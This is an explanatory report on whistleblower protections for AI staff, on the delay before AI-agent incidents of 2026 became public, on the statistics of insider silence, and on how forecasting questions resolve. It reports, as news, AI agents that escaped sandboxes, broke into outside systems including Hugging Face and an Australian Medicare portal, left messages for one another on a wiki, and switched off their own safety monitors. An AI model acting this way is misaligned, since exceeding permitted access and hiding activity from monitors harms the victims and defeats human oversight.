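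Intruders may be able to exploit the same gap that an AI agent used to escape. An engineer who can show this can report an ordinary security flaw, without having to argue about whether a model is a person. A lawyer would probably advise framing the report that way.

### What if the company fixed it quietly?

The last row of the table depends on the word "appropriately", which the bill does not define. The company would argue that closing the gap within hours was an appropriate response. The engineer might reply that other sandboxes had the same flaw, or that nobody warned the owner of the outside machines. The bill doesn't require companies to tell the public or the government about an escape, so secrecy alone is a poor basis for a complaint. The engineer would have a much stronger complaint with a log showing that the same gap was still open a week later.

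Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the phrase about failing to respond, so that the bill protects reports of the danger itself, as the law for federal employees does. They argue that the phrase requires a whistleblower to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that a company could cite any cosmetic fix in its defence. They may overstate the burden, since the engineer need only show a reasonable belief on both points. But they are right that nobody knows what the phrase means, and an engineer deciding whether to speak can't wait for a court to settle it.

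The phrase also gives less protection to early warnings. An on-call engineer who calls a regulator at 23:40, ten minutes after noticing the agent, would have a weaker claim than if they called the next morning, because the company wouldn't yet have had time to respond to the danger.

The phrase has some merit. Developers run tests to find dangers, and a lab that does this well will find many. Without the phrase, any alarming test result could support a protected report, even if the company was handling it competently, and officials might then receive more reports than they could read. Still, a few unnecessary reports seem less harmful than an engineer staying silent, and the word "substantial" already excludes trivial dangers.

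### Whom they could tell

The bill protects reports to the Attorney General (most likely the federal one), an appropriate regulatory official, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. It also protects reports within the company to a supervisor or to anyone the engineer reasonably believes has authority to investigate or act. The phrase "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" is not expressly limited to federal agencies, but Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add state regulators by name, so reports to California's emergency office may not be protected.

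The bill does not list the press or outside evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures, so it would have given Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR no more protection than SB 53. It might have protected his warnings to managers, if he reasonably believed that the company was failing to respond to a specific danger.

Congress is the most useful recipient on the list for anyone waiting for public evidence. Agencies tend to keep reports confidential, but members of Congress often publish letters about what they have learned. In October, for example, twenty House Democrats published a letter to Sam Altman about ignored warnings at OpenAI.

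The protection applies only to a "lawful act". An engineer who broke into a colleague's account to copy an incident ticket could lose protection, even if the ticket proved that the model escaped.

### Complaints, remedies and arbitration

Under the federal bill, a worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary has not made a final decision within 180 days, and the delay isn't due to the worker's bad faith, the worker could sue in federal court and request a jury trial.

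Under the federal bill, a worker can sue only after filing a complaint with the Labor Department. The bill borrows the procedure for that complaint from a law that protects airline workers, which gives them 90 days to file. The bill allows up to six years for the lawsuit itself, and possibly longer in some circumstances, so an engineer who had read only about the six years could miss the 90-day deadline.

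The federal bill also takes its burden of proof from the airline law, and the worker and the employer share it as they do under SB 53. Sayidali and colleagues give an example of how hard motive is to prove. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Gitau and colleagues want the rule California already has, which presumes retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. The employer could still rebut the presumption.

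A worker who wins would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. At an AI company, the size of the award depends heavily on whether equity counts as pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57 percent is equity. Assuming half is equity, double pay for a lost year would be about $557,000 if a court counts only wages and about $1.1 million if it also counts equity. Courts have not settled whether shares an employee has yet to earn count as back pay, so Gitau and colleagues ask Congress to include them explicitly.

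The bill offers no financial reward for reporting, unlike the SEC's programme. A company could not make workers sign away their rights under the bill or force them into arbitration before they seek relief. This could matter to outsiders, because arbitration is usually private, while a lawsuit can put internal messages and incident tickets on the public record.

### The bill's progress in Congress

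Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) on 15 May 2025 with three Democratic and two Republican co-sponsors. The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Grassley's office, describes a letter from 22 groups urging the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to back the bill.

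In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). This procedure is fast, but a single senator can stop it, so an objection would not prove that most senators opposed the bill. The bill was still pending on 5 November, so the attempt failed, but Legal 500 does not name an objector or give a reason. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* describes how another request for unanimous consent that month was blocked by a Democrat who wanted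 the Senate to pass his own bill instead.

Congress had not finished the defense bill by 1 December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If Congress adopted the amendment, the record for S. 1792 could still show no progress, so checking whether the protections became law also requires reading the final text of the defense bill.

This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. Supporters would have to reintroduce the proposal and start again in committee. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, so Grassley will no longer chair a committee, but three of the bill's six original Senate sponsors were Democrats. Unless the defense bill included the protections, an engineer who speaks out in early 2027 will not have them. Even if it did, similar wording would probably not help the three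 researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, because S. 1792 as introduced has no clause covering earlier retaliation.

### What supporters want to change

Gitau and colleagues propose amendments that would protect employees who go public when officials or managers have failed to act within a reasonable time, when the danger is imminent and serious, or when reporting through official routes would be futile or lead to retaliation. The protection would not cover classified information. They concede that no US law lets employees go directly to the public in this way. As with the similar request in the right to warn letter, one objection is that an employee could wrongly decide that a danger is imminent.

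They would also forbid companies to use contracts that discourage reports, as the SEC already does for securities. The bill as written makes nondisclosure agreements unenforceable against protected reports, but an engineer who doesn't know that may never report anything. Foreign staff have another reason to keep quiet, since losing a job can mean losing the right to live in the country. The analysis recommends that Congress let them stay and work while a complaint is pending.

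Employers would also face heavier penalties, with proposed fines of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $300 million for a company with revenue of $30 billion. The analysis proposes making deliberate retaliation a crime. Employers could reasonably object that a manager who fears prison may hesitate to dismiss anyone who has raised a concern, even someone who deserves to be dismissed. The bill's supporters have not agreed on all of this. Luskin mainly wants the bill to cover reports that a company broke its own safety rules. That change would have protected people who complained about rushed tests of GPT-4o.

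### How a federal law could weaken state protection

Congress is also considering bills that would override state AI laws. Transparency International U.S. (2025) argued that Congress should pass the whistleblower bill as a minimum and leave state protections in place. The whistleblower bill would protect reports that a company broke federal law, but not reports that it broke state law. If Congress overrides state rules without writing its own, whistleblowers will have fewer legal violations to report.

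The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would require developers of the most capable models to report safety incidents and submit to outside review. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the bill would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. If it replaced SB 53's section on retaliation, Californian staff would lose that protection. If it removed only the duties to publish and report, the section would survive, but staff could no longer complain that the company had broken those duties. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan has since been rewriting the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

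The Great American AI Act, the draft package from which the FRONTIER Act came, included its own whistleblower protections, but Sayidali and colleagues considered Grassley's bill the stronger proposal.

### The European Union

European law goes further than the American bill on several points. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires each member state to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and the AI Act added breaches of its own rules to that list from 2 August 2026. The Directive covers employees, former employees, contractors and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. They need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. An employer that then punishes them must prove it had a justified reason.

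Whistleblowers can report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In November 2025 the office opened an online tool that accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets its staff reply without learning the sender's identity. Karl Koch and Abra Ganz, who helped analyse the American bill, advised on the tool, according to Gitau and colleagues.

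The engineer would still have to connect the escape to a breach of the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. A serious incident involves harm, such as a death or major damage to property, so the model's nine hours on outside machines, which did no harm, would probably not count. Poor monitoring might breach the duty to reduce risk. The company could reply that the duties apply only to models on the EU market, and that it had never released this one.

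Protection also depends on where the employee works. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but European law would probably not stop an American employer from dismissing them. An engineer in a Dublin office would have a much better claim.

The Directive can also protect whistleblowers who go to the press. Normally they must first report to an authority, and can go public only if it takes no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They can go public at once if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the public interest is in imminent or obvious danger, or that the authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach. A Dublin engineer who reported an escape to the AI Office in March and saw no appropriate action by July might therefore lawfully give a newspaper logs that a colleague in California could be fired for sharing.

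## How soon an account would come, and what silence shows

In 2026, news that an AI agent had escaped often took about three months to reach the public by any route. An EU whistleblower may have to wait roughly that long before going to the press. A few weeks without news about a lab is therefore very little evidence that nothing happened. How much a longer silence shows depends on how many people would have known of a loss of control, when they would have found out, and how readily such people talk.

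The disclosure lag is the time between an event and the first public account of it. The incidents of 2026 are the best evidence of how long it tends to be.

### What OpenAI's staff knew before Hugging Face spoke

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in gives these dates:

- 26 May: by this date agents had reached the internet without permission, and at about the same time an internal team noticed some of it.
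- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the agents' test continue.
- 4 to 6 July: the agents' activity knocked out an internal server. Staff found signs that an intruder had administrator control of it, took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the route they had used. They also told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the flaw.
- 8 July: a day after the tests resumed, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.
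- 11 to 13 July: agents broke into Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the attack.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data.
- 20 July: a day after another alert, OpenAI's staff found evidence that their own agents were involved, and told Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI told the public.

The public heard about the earlier escape later still. OpenAI first described the agents' message board at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). That was 71 days after the internal team noticed something in May. The Philadelphia Inquirer's account of the talk says staff failed to notice for weeks, and the May sighting became public only when the technical report came out three weeks after the talk.

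For those 71 days, somebody at OpenAI could have told a reporter that agents were getting onto the internet without permission. At first only one team could have done so. The on-call staff could have from late June, and the people who repaired the server could have from July. Each group probably knew only part of the story. No public account from any of them is known.

Insiders had no such opportunity with the break-in itself, because Hugging Face announced it four days before OpenAI's staff worked out that their agents were involved. On 15 July the silence of OpenAI's employees was no evidence that the company had its agents under control, because nobody there knew the agents were involved.

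### Who told the public first

The table lists the earlier escape as a separate incident. The lag is the time from the first known day of the incident to the first public account, even if that account did not name the AI company.

| Incident | When it happened | When staff knew | First public source | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents first reach the internet | By 26 May | About 26 May (one team) | The company, 5 August | 71 days |
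| Hugging Face break-in | 11–13 July | 20 July | The victim, 16 July | 5 days (10 until OpenAI admitted it) |
| German-language wiki | From May | Some weeks before September | Outside researchers, through Reuters, 4 September | 3 to 4 months |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | The victim's government, 23 September | 97 days |
| US government websites | Summer | Before September's end | Outside researchers and an unnamed person, through The New York Times, 25 September | Weeks to months |
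| Anthropic's three breached organisations | From April | Not at first | The company, 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Meta's test | Not given | Not given | The press, August | Unknown |
| Google's test | Not given | Not given | Unclear | Unknown |

The wiki is DseWiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit. OpenAI's agents used it to leave messages for one another. Its moderators were deleting the agents' pages by June, but the story reached the news only after two outside researchers found more than 15,000 edits in late August. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in undisclosed AI breakout*, a Reuters story, cites two people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents' posts stopped abruptly after visits from web addresses linked to OpenAI, and that the researchers inferred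 that employees had found the activity and shut the agents down. If so, some staff may have known for longer than Reuters' sources said.

LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards* reports that OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident the next day and said its disclosure practices "need to expand". According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI explained the delay by saying that the wiki posts had looked like another case of a kind of misbehaviour it had already written about, while it had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident. Staff who saw the posts as familiar misbehaviour would have seen nothing worth telling anyone, though an outsider might suspect a cover-up.

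The Australian case is the best documented, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets them out in order. An agent researching medical spending got into a portal for Medicare statistics early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in San Francisco). OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September the team emailed the agency responsible, Services Australia, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff opened the email a day and a half later.

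Australia then kept quiet too. The agency's head of cybersecurity told a minister's office that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach unless both sides consented. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September, 13 days after the email, and called OpenAI's delay "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Silence therefore does not show that there was no victim, since organisations have their own reasons to hold back, including the need to check what happened.

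CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* credits The New York Times with the first report on the US sites. According to Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026), the newspaper relied on an unnamed person and on the research lab Transluce, which had found traces of the agents' activity on the open web. OpenAI confirmed incidents involving the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, but said none of them amounted to a breach. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* dates the events only to "this summer", so the first report could have come anywhere from a few weeks to nearly four months after them.

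Fewer dates are available for the other companies. Anthropic disclosed its three cases on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) traces the tests back to April. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, Meta commented in August only to confirm a report by The Information. The article gives no date for Meta's test or Google's.

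None of the eight incidents first became public through an identified whistleblower. Victims or their governments were the first to disclose two of them, outside researchers two, and the companies two. At least two of the news reports, on the wiki and on the US government sites, drew on unnamed people, but in both cases outside researchers had also found evidence independently. The reports describe these sources only as "familiar" with the matter, which could include lawyers, contractors or officials as well as employees. The Information may also have had a source inside Meta.

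Koch and his co-authors, who campaign for whistleblowers, argue that a company left to police itself "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". Their argument is supported by the four incidents that outsiders revealed before the companies did. But Anthropic came forward on its own, and in September OpenAI published six incidents as the first reports under a new disclosure framework, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). By then, though, OpenAI had already drawn public criticism for its handling of the wiki.

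### When an insider could have been first

A disclosure lag consists of the time until staff notice an event and the time from then until somebody tells the public. An insider can shorten only the second part. In the Medicare case the lag was 97 days, of which up to 55 passed before OpenAI's security team recorded the breach and at least 42 passed afterwards. OpenAI employees didn't mention the Australian health portal in July because they didn't know about it.

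This makes the absence of whistleblowers less striking. Insiders are known to have had time to speak first about the earlier escape, the Medicare portal and the wiki. They probably also had time with the US sites, since OpenAI had notified the agencies before the story broke. They had no chance to speak first about the Hugging Face break-in, and outsiders can't tell whether they had one in the other three cases.

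The table probably understates how long incidents take to come out, because it can't include those that are still secret. If some escapes take two years to come out, the ones from 2026 will surface in 2028. OpenAI reportedly admitted to California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, but the table lists only a handful of cases. In October, Forlini (2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*) reported that the company had rated two of four further incidents "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened.

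Newer incidents have come out faster. According to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, agents at OpenAI switched off or removed their own monitoring on 3 and 6 October, and the company published both cases on 20 October, 17 and 14 days later. In the framework it published in September, OpenAI promises to report incidents within six business days if they are ready to disclose, and within twelve if they need a minor investigation.

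The promise is weakest for the escapes that matter most to an outsider. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, OpenAI puts incidents that affect another organisation on its "Slow Track", where it intends to publish a first notice "as soon as possible". This is sensible because the victim may need time to fix the vulnerability before hackers read about it. But two weeks without a notice is much weaker evidence that no agent broke into another organisation's machines than that none misbehaved on OpenAI's own.

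Legal deadlines don't do much to inform the public either. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives a company five days from learning of a serious cybersecurity breach to report it, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that those reports go to authorities. A company can therefore meet every deadline without telling the public.

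### The arithmetic of silence

Suppose n people at a company know that an agent escaped, and each has a chance q of telling the public in any given month. For the secret to hold, every one of them must keep quiet every month. If they decide separately, the chance that they are all still silent m months after finding out is

(1 − q)^(nm)

Suppose 30 people know about the incident and each independently has a 1 percent chance of speaking out in any given month. Over six months that makes 180 person-months, so the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.99^180, or 16 percent. If the monthly chance is 0.1 percent, the chance of silence is 84 percent.

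Bayes' rule turns these figures into a probability that the escape happened. The calculation uses a prior of 5 percent and, for simplicity, treats invented reports as impossible, so silence is certain if there was no escape. The table shows the chance of six months of silence after a real escape, and the probability that an escape happened given that silence.

| People who know | q = 1 percent a month | q = 0.1 percent a month |
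|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74 percent silent, leaves 3.7 percent | 97 percent silent, leaves 4.9 percent |
| 30 | 16 percent silent, leaves 0.9 percent | 84 percent silent, leaves 4.2 percent |
| 300 | Almost never silent, leaves almost nothing | 17 percent silent, leaves 0.9 percent |

With 30 people, the silence is fairly strong evidence against an escape if each person has a 1 in 100 chance of speaking in a month, but hardly any evidence if the chance is 1 in 1,000. Few people have an opinion about which is closer, though anyone who says "it would have leaked by now" is assuming the higher chance.

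The incidents of 2026 give a rough upper limit on q. Insiders could have gone public first for 71 days about the earlier escape, 42 days about the Medicare portal, and perhaps three weeks about the wiki. If 30 people knew about each incident, that makes about 132 person-months in which nobody is known to have done so. If q were 2.2 percent, a silence that long would happen only 5 percent of the time, so q is probably lower. There is too little data to distinguish 1 percent from 0.1 percent, and if only ten people knew about each incident, the limit rises to more than 6 percent.

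The two people who spoke to Reuters about the wiki complicate the estimate. If they were employees and would have come forward anyway, two speakers in 132 person-months is a rate of about 1.5 percent per person per month. More likely, a reporter who already had the researchers' findings went looking for them. People may be much more willing to confirm a story than to start one, and q in the formula is the chance that someone starts one.

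The formula also assumes that staff know about the escape. If there is an even chance that they don't notice it during the six months, then with 30 people and q at 1 percent, the chance of silence after an escape rises from 16 percent to 58 percent. Silence then lowers the probability of an escape from 5 percent to 3 percent, rather than to 0.9 percent. OpenAI's staff were slow to recognise the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents, so an even chance is not an extreme assumption for an agent that does no visible damage.

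Victims and independent researchers may also discover and reveal an escape that reaches another company's systems, and the record of 2026 suggests they are at least as likely as employees to be first. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to Tom's Guide, and any of them could have told a journalist. Few outsiders would notice an agent running quietly on rented machines, so their silence would be weaker evidence that no such escape had happened.

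### Grimes's model of leaking secrets

David Robert Grimes made the best-known attempt to measure how readily people give secrets away, in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He wanted to test whether a very large conspiracy, such as a faked Moon landing, could have stayed hidden. In his model each conspirator has a small, fixed chance p of exposing the secret in a year. With N conspirators, the chance that at least one does so within a year is

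φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and he treats φ as the rate at which the secret fails, so that the chance of exposure within t years is

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

To estimate p, Grimes used three secrets that had come out. The first was the mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden revealed, which he modelled as 30,000 people keeping quiet for six years. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, modelled as 6,700 people keeping quiet for 25 years. The third was the FBI's use of unreliable forensic evidence, modelled as 500 people keeping quiet for six years. For each secret, he chose the value of p that gave it an even chance of coming out in the time it lasted. The lowest value, from the NSA case, was about 4 in a million per person per year.

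At that rate, a faked Moon landing involving 411,000 people would have had a 95 percent chance of exposure within 3.7 years. A conspiracy of more than about 2,500 people would have more than a 5 percent chance of exposure within five years.

Grimes could study only secrets that came out, so his rates are probably too high for secrets in general. But his headcounts push the rates down. The 30,000 he used for the NSA is roughly the size of the whole agency, and if only 3,000 people knew about the surveillance, p would be ten times higher. His FBI estimate, from a much smaller group, is about 60 times the NSA one. It is also doubtful that Tuskegee was a secret in the relevant sense, because doctors published results from the study in medical journals for decades, though nobody had brought it to a newspaper. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the health service, first complained internally in 1966,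 and the press had the story in 1972.

Because φ can't exceed 1, the formula implies that even a billion conspirators would need three years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure. It can also make the total chance of exposure go down if the number of conspirators falls over time, as people die or lose touch. That is impossible, because past exposure can't be undone. The simpler expression (1 − q)^(nm) has neither problem but, like the formula, it assumes that everyone decides independently and at a constant rate.

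Even Grimes's highest rate gives a 99.6 percent chance that 30 people at an AI lab would all stay silent for six months, so their silence would leave a 5 percent prior at about 5 percent. That rate is probably too low for an AI lab. More than two dozen people talked to Axios for a single article about unreleased models, and AI companies don't have the security clearances and criminal penalties that keep NSA staff quiet. Grimes's work is more useful as a warning that an estimated leak rate can change greatly with a guess about who knew.

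### Why colleagues don't decide independently

Thirty people in the same company don't decide independently whether to leak, because they have the same contracts and lawyers and have watched the same colleagues lose their jobs. They also tend to share a view of what happened. If a manager tells the team that an escape was a routine test failure, as OpenAI apparently thought the wiki posts were, nobody thinks there is anything to report. In the extreme case, where all 30 follow one person's judgement, the chance of six silent months at a q of 1 percent rises from 16 percent to 94 percent.

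When one person speaks out, it becomes easier for others to follow, and reporters call everybody who worked with the first source. Accounts therefore tend to come in clusters after a long silence. But each person may assume that a colleague has already told the authorities, which would make a large group quieter than the formula implies.

A simple way to allow for this is to treat the kind of company as unknown. Suppose q is equally likely to be 1 percent for everyone or 0.1 percent for everyone. The chance of six silent months after an escape is then the average of 16 and 84 percent, or 50 percent. Using the average q of 0.55 percent instead would give 37 percent. That method overstates how strongly silence counts against an escape, because it treats the decisions as independent when they all depend on the same unknown q.

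Later months of silence are also weaker evidence against an escape. If an escape happened and six months have passed in silence, there is an 84 percent chance that the company is the tight-lipped kind. The chance of another six silent months is then about 73 percent, compared with 50 percent for the first six. The probability of an escape therefore falls from 5 percent to 2.6 percent in the first half-year, but only to 1.9 percent in the second. A forecaster who keeps halving the probability every six months will lower it too far.

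When a company is silent, it is therefore most useful to learn how its staff behaved after incidents that are known to have happened. If its smaller embarrassments reach the press within weeks, silence about a large one is some evidence that it didn't happen. If a lawsuit or a victim later reveals incidents that dozens of employees knew about, q should be lowered, and every earlier silence at that company should count for less.

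### Silence after somebody has spoken

In the invented case, the engineer's account, before any denial, gave a 34 percent probability that the agent had escaped. Suppose that two months after the story appears, none of the 30 people who could have read the logs has confirmed it. If each of them had a 1 percent chance per month of confirming a true story, all 30 would stay quiet that long 55 percent of the time, and the probability of an escape would fall to 22 percent. If the chance were 0.1 percent a month, the probability would fall only to 33 percent.

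Both rates may stop applying once a story is published, because publication changes what people do. Colleagues can confirm the story without having to be the first to talk. But the story can also prompt a search for its source, which scares off people who might have talked. The wiki story suggests that the first effect can be strong, and OpenAI's hunt for leakers suggests that the second can be too.

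A reporter can learn more by asking than by waiting. Suppose six people were on call that night, and each would independently confirm a true story to a reporter 20 percent of the time. If the escape happened, there is a 26 percent chance (0.8^6) that all six would decline, so six refusals lower the probability of an escape from 34 to 12 percent. But if the six spoke to the same company lawyer that morning and would all give the same answer, they count as one person, and the probability drops only to 30 percent. Before drawing a conclusion from six refusals, the reporter should ask at least one of the six whether the company told them what to say.

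## Writing and resolving a forecasting question that accepts insider testimony

A forecaster can give the engineer's account a 12 or 30 percent chance of being true, but a forecasting question must eventually resolve to a definite answer. Its written resolution criteria determine whether an insider's account can lead to a yes. Most published questions about AI incidents either rule that out or leave it unclear.

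### What published questions accept as proof

Many of these questions depend on the number of deaths or the amount of financial damage. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from mid-2026, the median expert gave a 62 percent probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, gave 70 percent. Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts and staff decide the answers, has a similar question with a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion (Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*). The engineer's agent hurt nobody, so its escape would not meet either threshold, even if the company admitted it.

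Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* is closer in subject. Manifold is a website where people bet play money on questions that users write. The question requires a "credible, documented incident" in 2026 in which an AI system that had slipped out of control directly caused more than $100 million in damage. Its rules accept incident databases, court documents, company filings and credible reporting from major outlets, but don't specify whether an article about an insider's unconfirmed claim is enough.

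Incident databases are a poor test. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents that also lists warnings. One entry, *OpenAI Employees Warn of Existential AI Risk and Demand Safety Oversight* (2024), records a general warning by staff, not an incident. Another, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), covers a real break-in, but its summary is AI-generated and carries a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

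Other questions do not accept insider testimony at all. Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights* resolves yes only if the lab itself discloses the theft of a model. Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* requires an official report or major news coverage of official findings. The system must also be "deployed", so an escape during a company's own tests might not count.

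Two questions leave more room for insider testimony. Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* accepts a press investigation as its lowest tier of proof, provided it has several independent sources, technical details and on-the-record statements. But an explicit denial by the AI company weighs heavily against a yes, and Microsoft's denial about GPT-4 in India shows how that rule could lead to a wrong resolution. Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* requires only a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that the event is more likely than not. Its author decides, and has promised not to trade. None of these questions mentions whistleblowers.

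### What "credible reporting" leaves open

Polymarket, a cryptocurrency betting market, settles many questions by "a consensus of credible reporting". According to Polymarket Guide's *A Consensus of Credible Reporting*, this normally means that several reputable outlets have independently confirmed the event, though one clear, uncontested report from an agency such as Reuters may be enough. Several outlets repeating the same CNN story don't count as independent confirmation. Leaks, unconfirmed claims and the absence of a denial are not enough.

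The phrase "credible reporting" is hardest to apply when a newspaper reports an allegation. If Reuters writes that an agent escaped, it is vouching for the escape, but if it writes that an engineer says an agent escaped, it is vouching only that the engineer said so. Both articles are credible reporting, so a question that accepts insider testimony has to specify which kind counts.

Even a participant speaking on the record may not satisfy the resolution rule. Devor (2026) reported in Barron's that two weeks into the Iran war, a reporter asked President Trump whether he had spoken to Xi Jinping about it, and Trump said, "I have." About $12 million in bets depended on whether the two would talk in March, and at the end of the month Polymarket declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting that they had. Trump had not said when they spoke, which may have been a reason for caution.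 A whistleblower who does not say when a model escaped creates the same problem.

Polymarket sends disputes to a vote of holders of the cryptocurrency token UMA, and Devor notes that some voters have financial incentives that could affect their votes. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a "YES" UFO vote* describes a market on the declassification of UFO files that resolved yes although no credible reporting supported that outcome.

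### Four standards, and the mistakes each one makes

A forecasting question that accepts insider testimony could set any of four standards of proof. The error rates below are illustrative, not measured, because they reuse the earlier calculations and their 5 percent prior. They cover only whether an agent escaped.

| Standard | False yes | False no | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company confirms | Very rare | Common, since the company can stay silent | Up to the company |
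| One insider has documents | More than half, if the documents rule out lies but not mistakes | Rare | Short |
| Two independent first-hand witnesses agree | About one in five | Common when few people saw the event | Until a second person speaks |
| A panel thinks the event more than 90 percent likely | Fewer than one in ten, if the panel judges probabilities well | Common when the evidence is good but incomplete | Set by the panel's timetable |

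Company confirmation is the easiest standard to apply. Ease matters because Metaculus rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important, according to its *Question Writing*. But this standard lets the company prevent a "yes" resolution by refusing to confirm the incident. The same difficulty arose over Venezuela's presidential election, on which people had traded more than $6 million. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner while the opposition and observers alleged fraud, so official information pointed to one answer and credible reporting to another, according to *When prediction markets fail*, published by the investment firm a16z crypto.

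The arguments for accepting one insider with documents are that the question can resolve sooner and that few escapes have more than one witness willing to talk. A genuine log rules out most lies, but the insider may still have misread it, for example by mistaking a contractor's machines for a stranger's. If lying is ruled out but error is not, the account has a 41 percent chance of being true on the earlier figures. This standard would be safe only if the documents also had to show who owned the machines.

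A rule requiring two independent witnesses protects against one person's mistake or grudge, and a resolver can apply it without arithmetic. It works badly for an event that only three people saw. It also tempts reporters and resolvers to count a colleague who only heard the story from the first witness.

A panel can weigh all of this, and it can privately read documents that a witness is afraid to publish. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposed a "resolution council" for questions with no clear source. Metaculus uses such councils for questions it thinks could be among the most important 1 percent on the site. The drawback is that forecasters have to trust the judges. One trader on Manifold's *The first real AI safety incident* wrote that they would bet the price down to 20 percent if the answer did not depend on the author's own assessment. The price of such a question partly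 reflects how people expect the judge to decide.

The 90 percent threshold produces many false noes. If a well-calibrated panel rates ten separate accounts at 80 percent, about eight of the events happened, but all ten questions resolve no. A threshold of 50 percent would give the fewest wrong answers. Choosing 90 makes sense only for someone who thinks a false yes is about nine times as bad as a false no. That view is defensible because a yes accuses a particular company, people will cite it as an established fact, and anyone who has bet on yes has a reason to manufacture that result. A lower threshold suits an official who mainly fears missing a warning.

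### Why the evidence needs a later deadline than the event

Manifold's question on loss of control requires the incident to happen and be publicly documented by 31 December 2026. If an agent escaped on 30 December, the escape would have to be documented by the next day. A trader who asked about incidents from early 2026 that might be uncovered later was told that any incident in 2026 counts, but this did not change the documentation deadline.

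In 2026, Polymarket traders disputed a market on whether Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin, would sell some within a set period. Strategy did sell some in that period but disclosed the sale only afterwards. Some traders argued that the date of the sale should decide the market, but UMA token holders upheld a "No" outcome, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*. One trader claimed to have lost $500,000.

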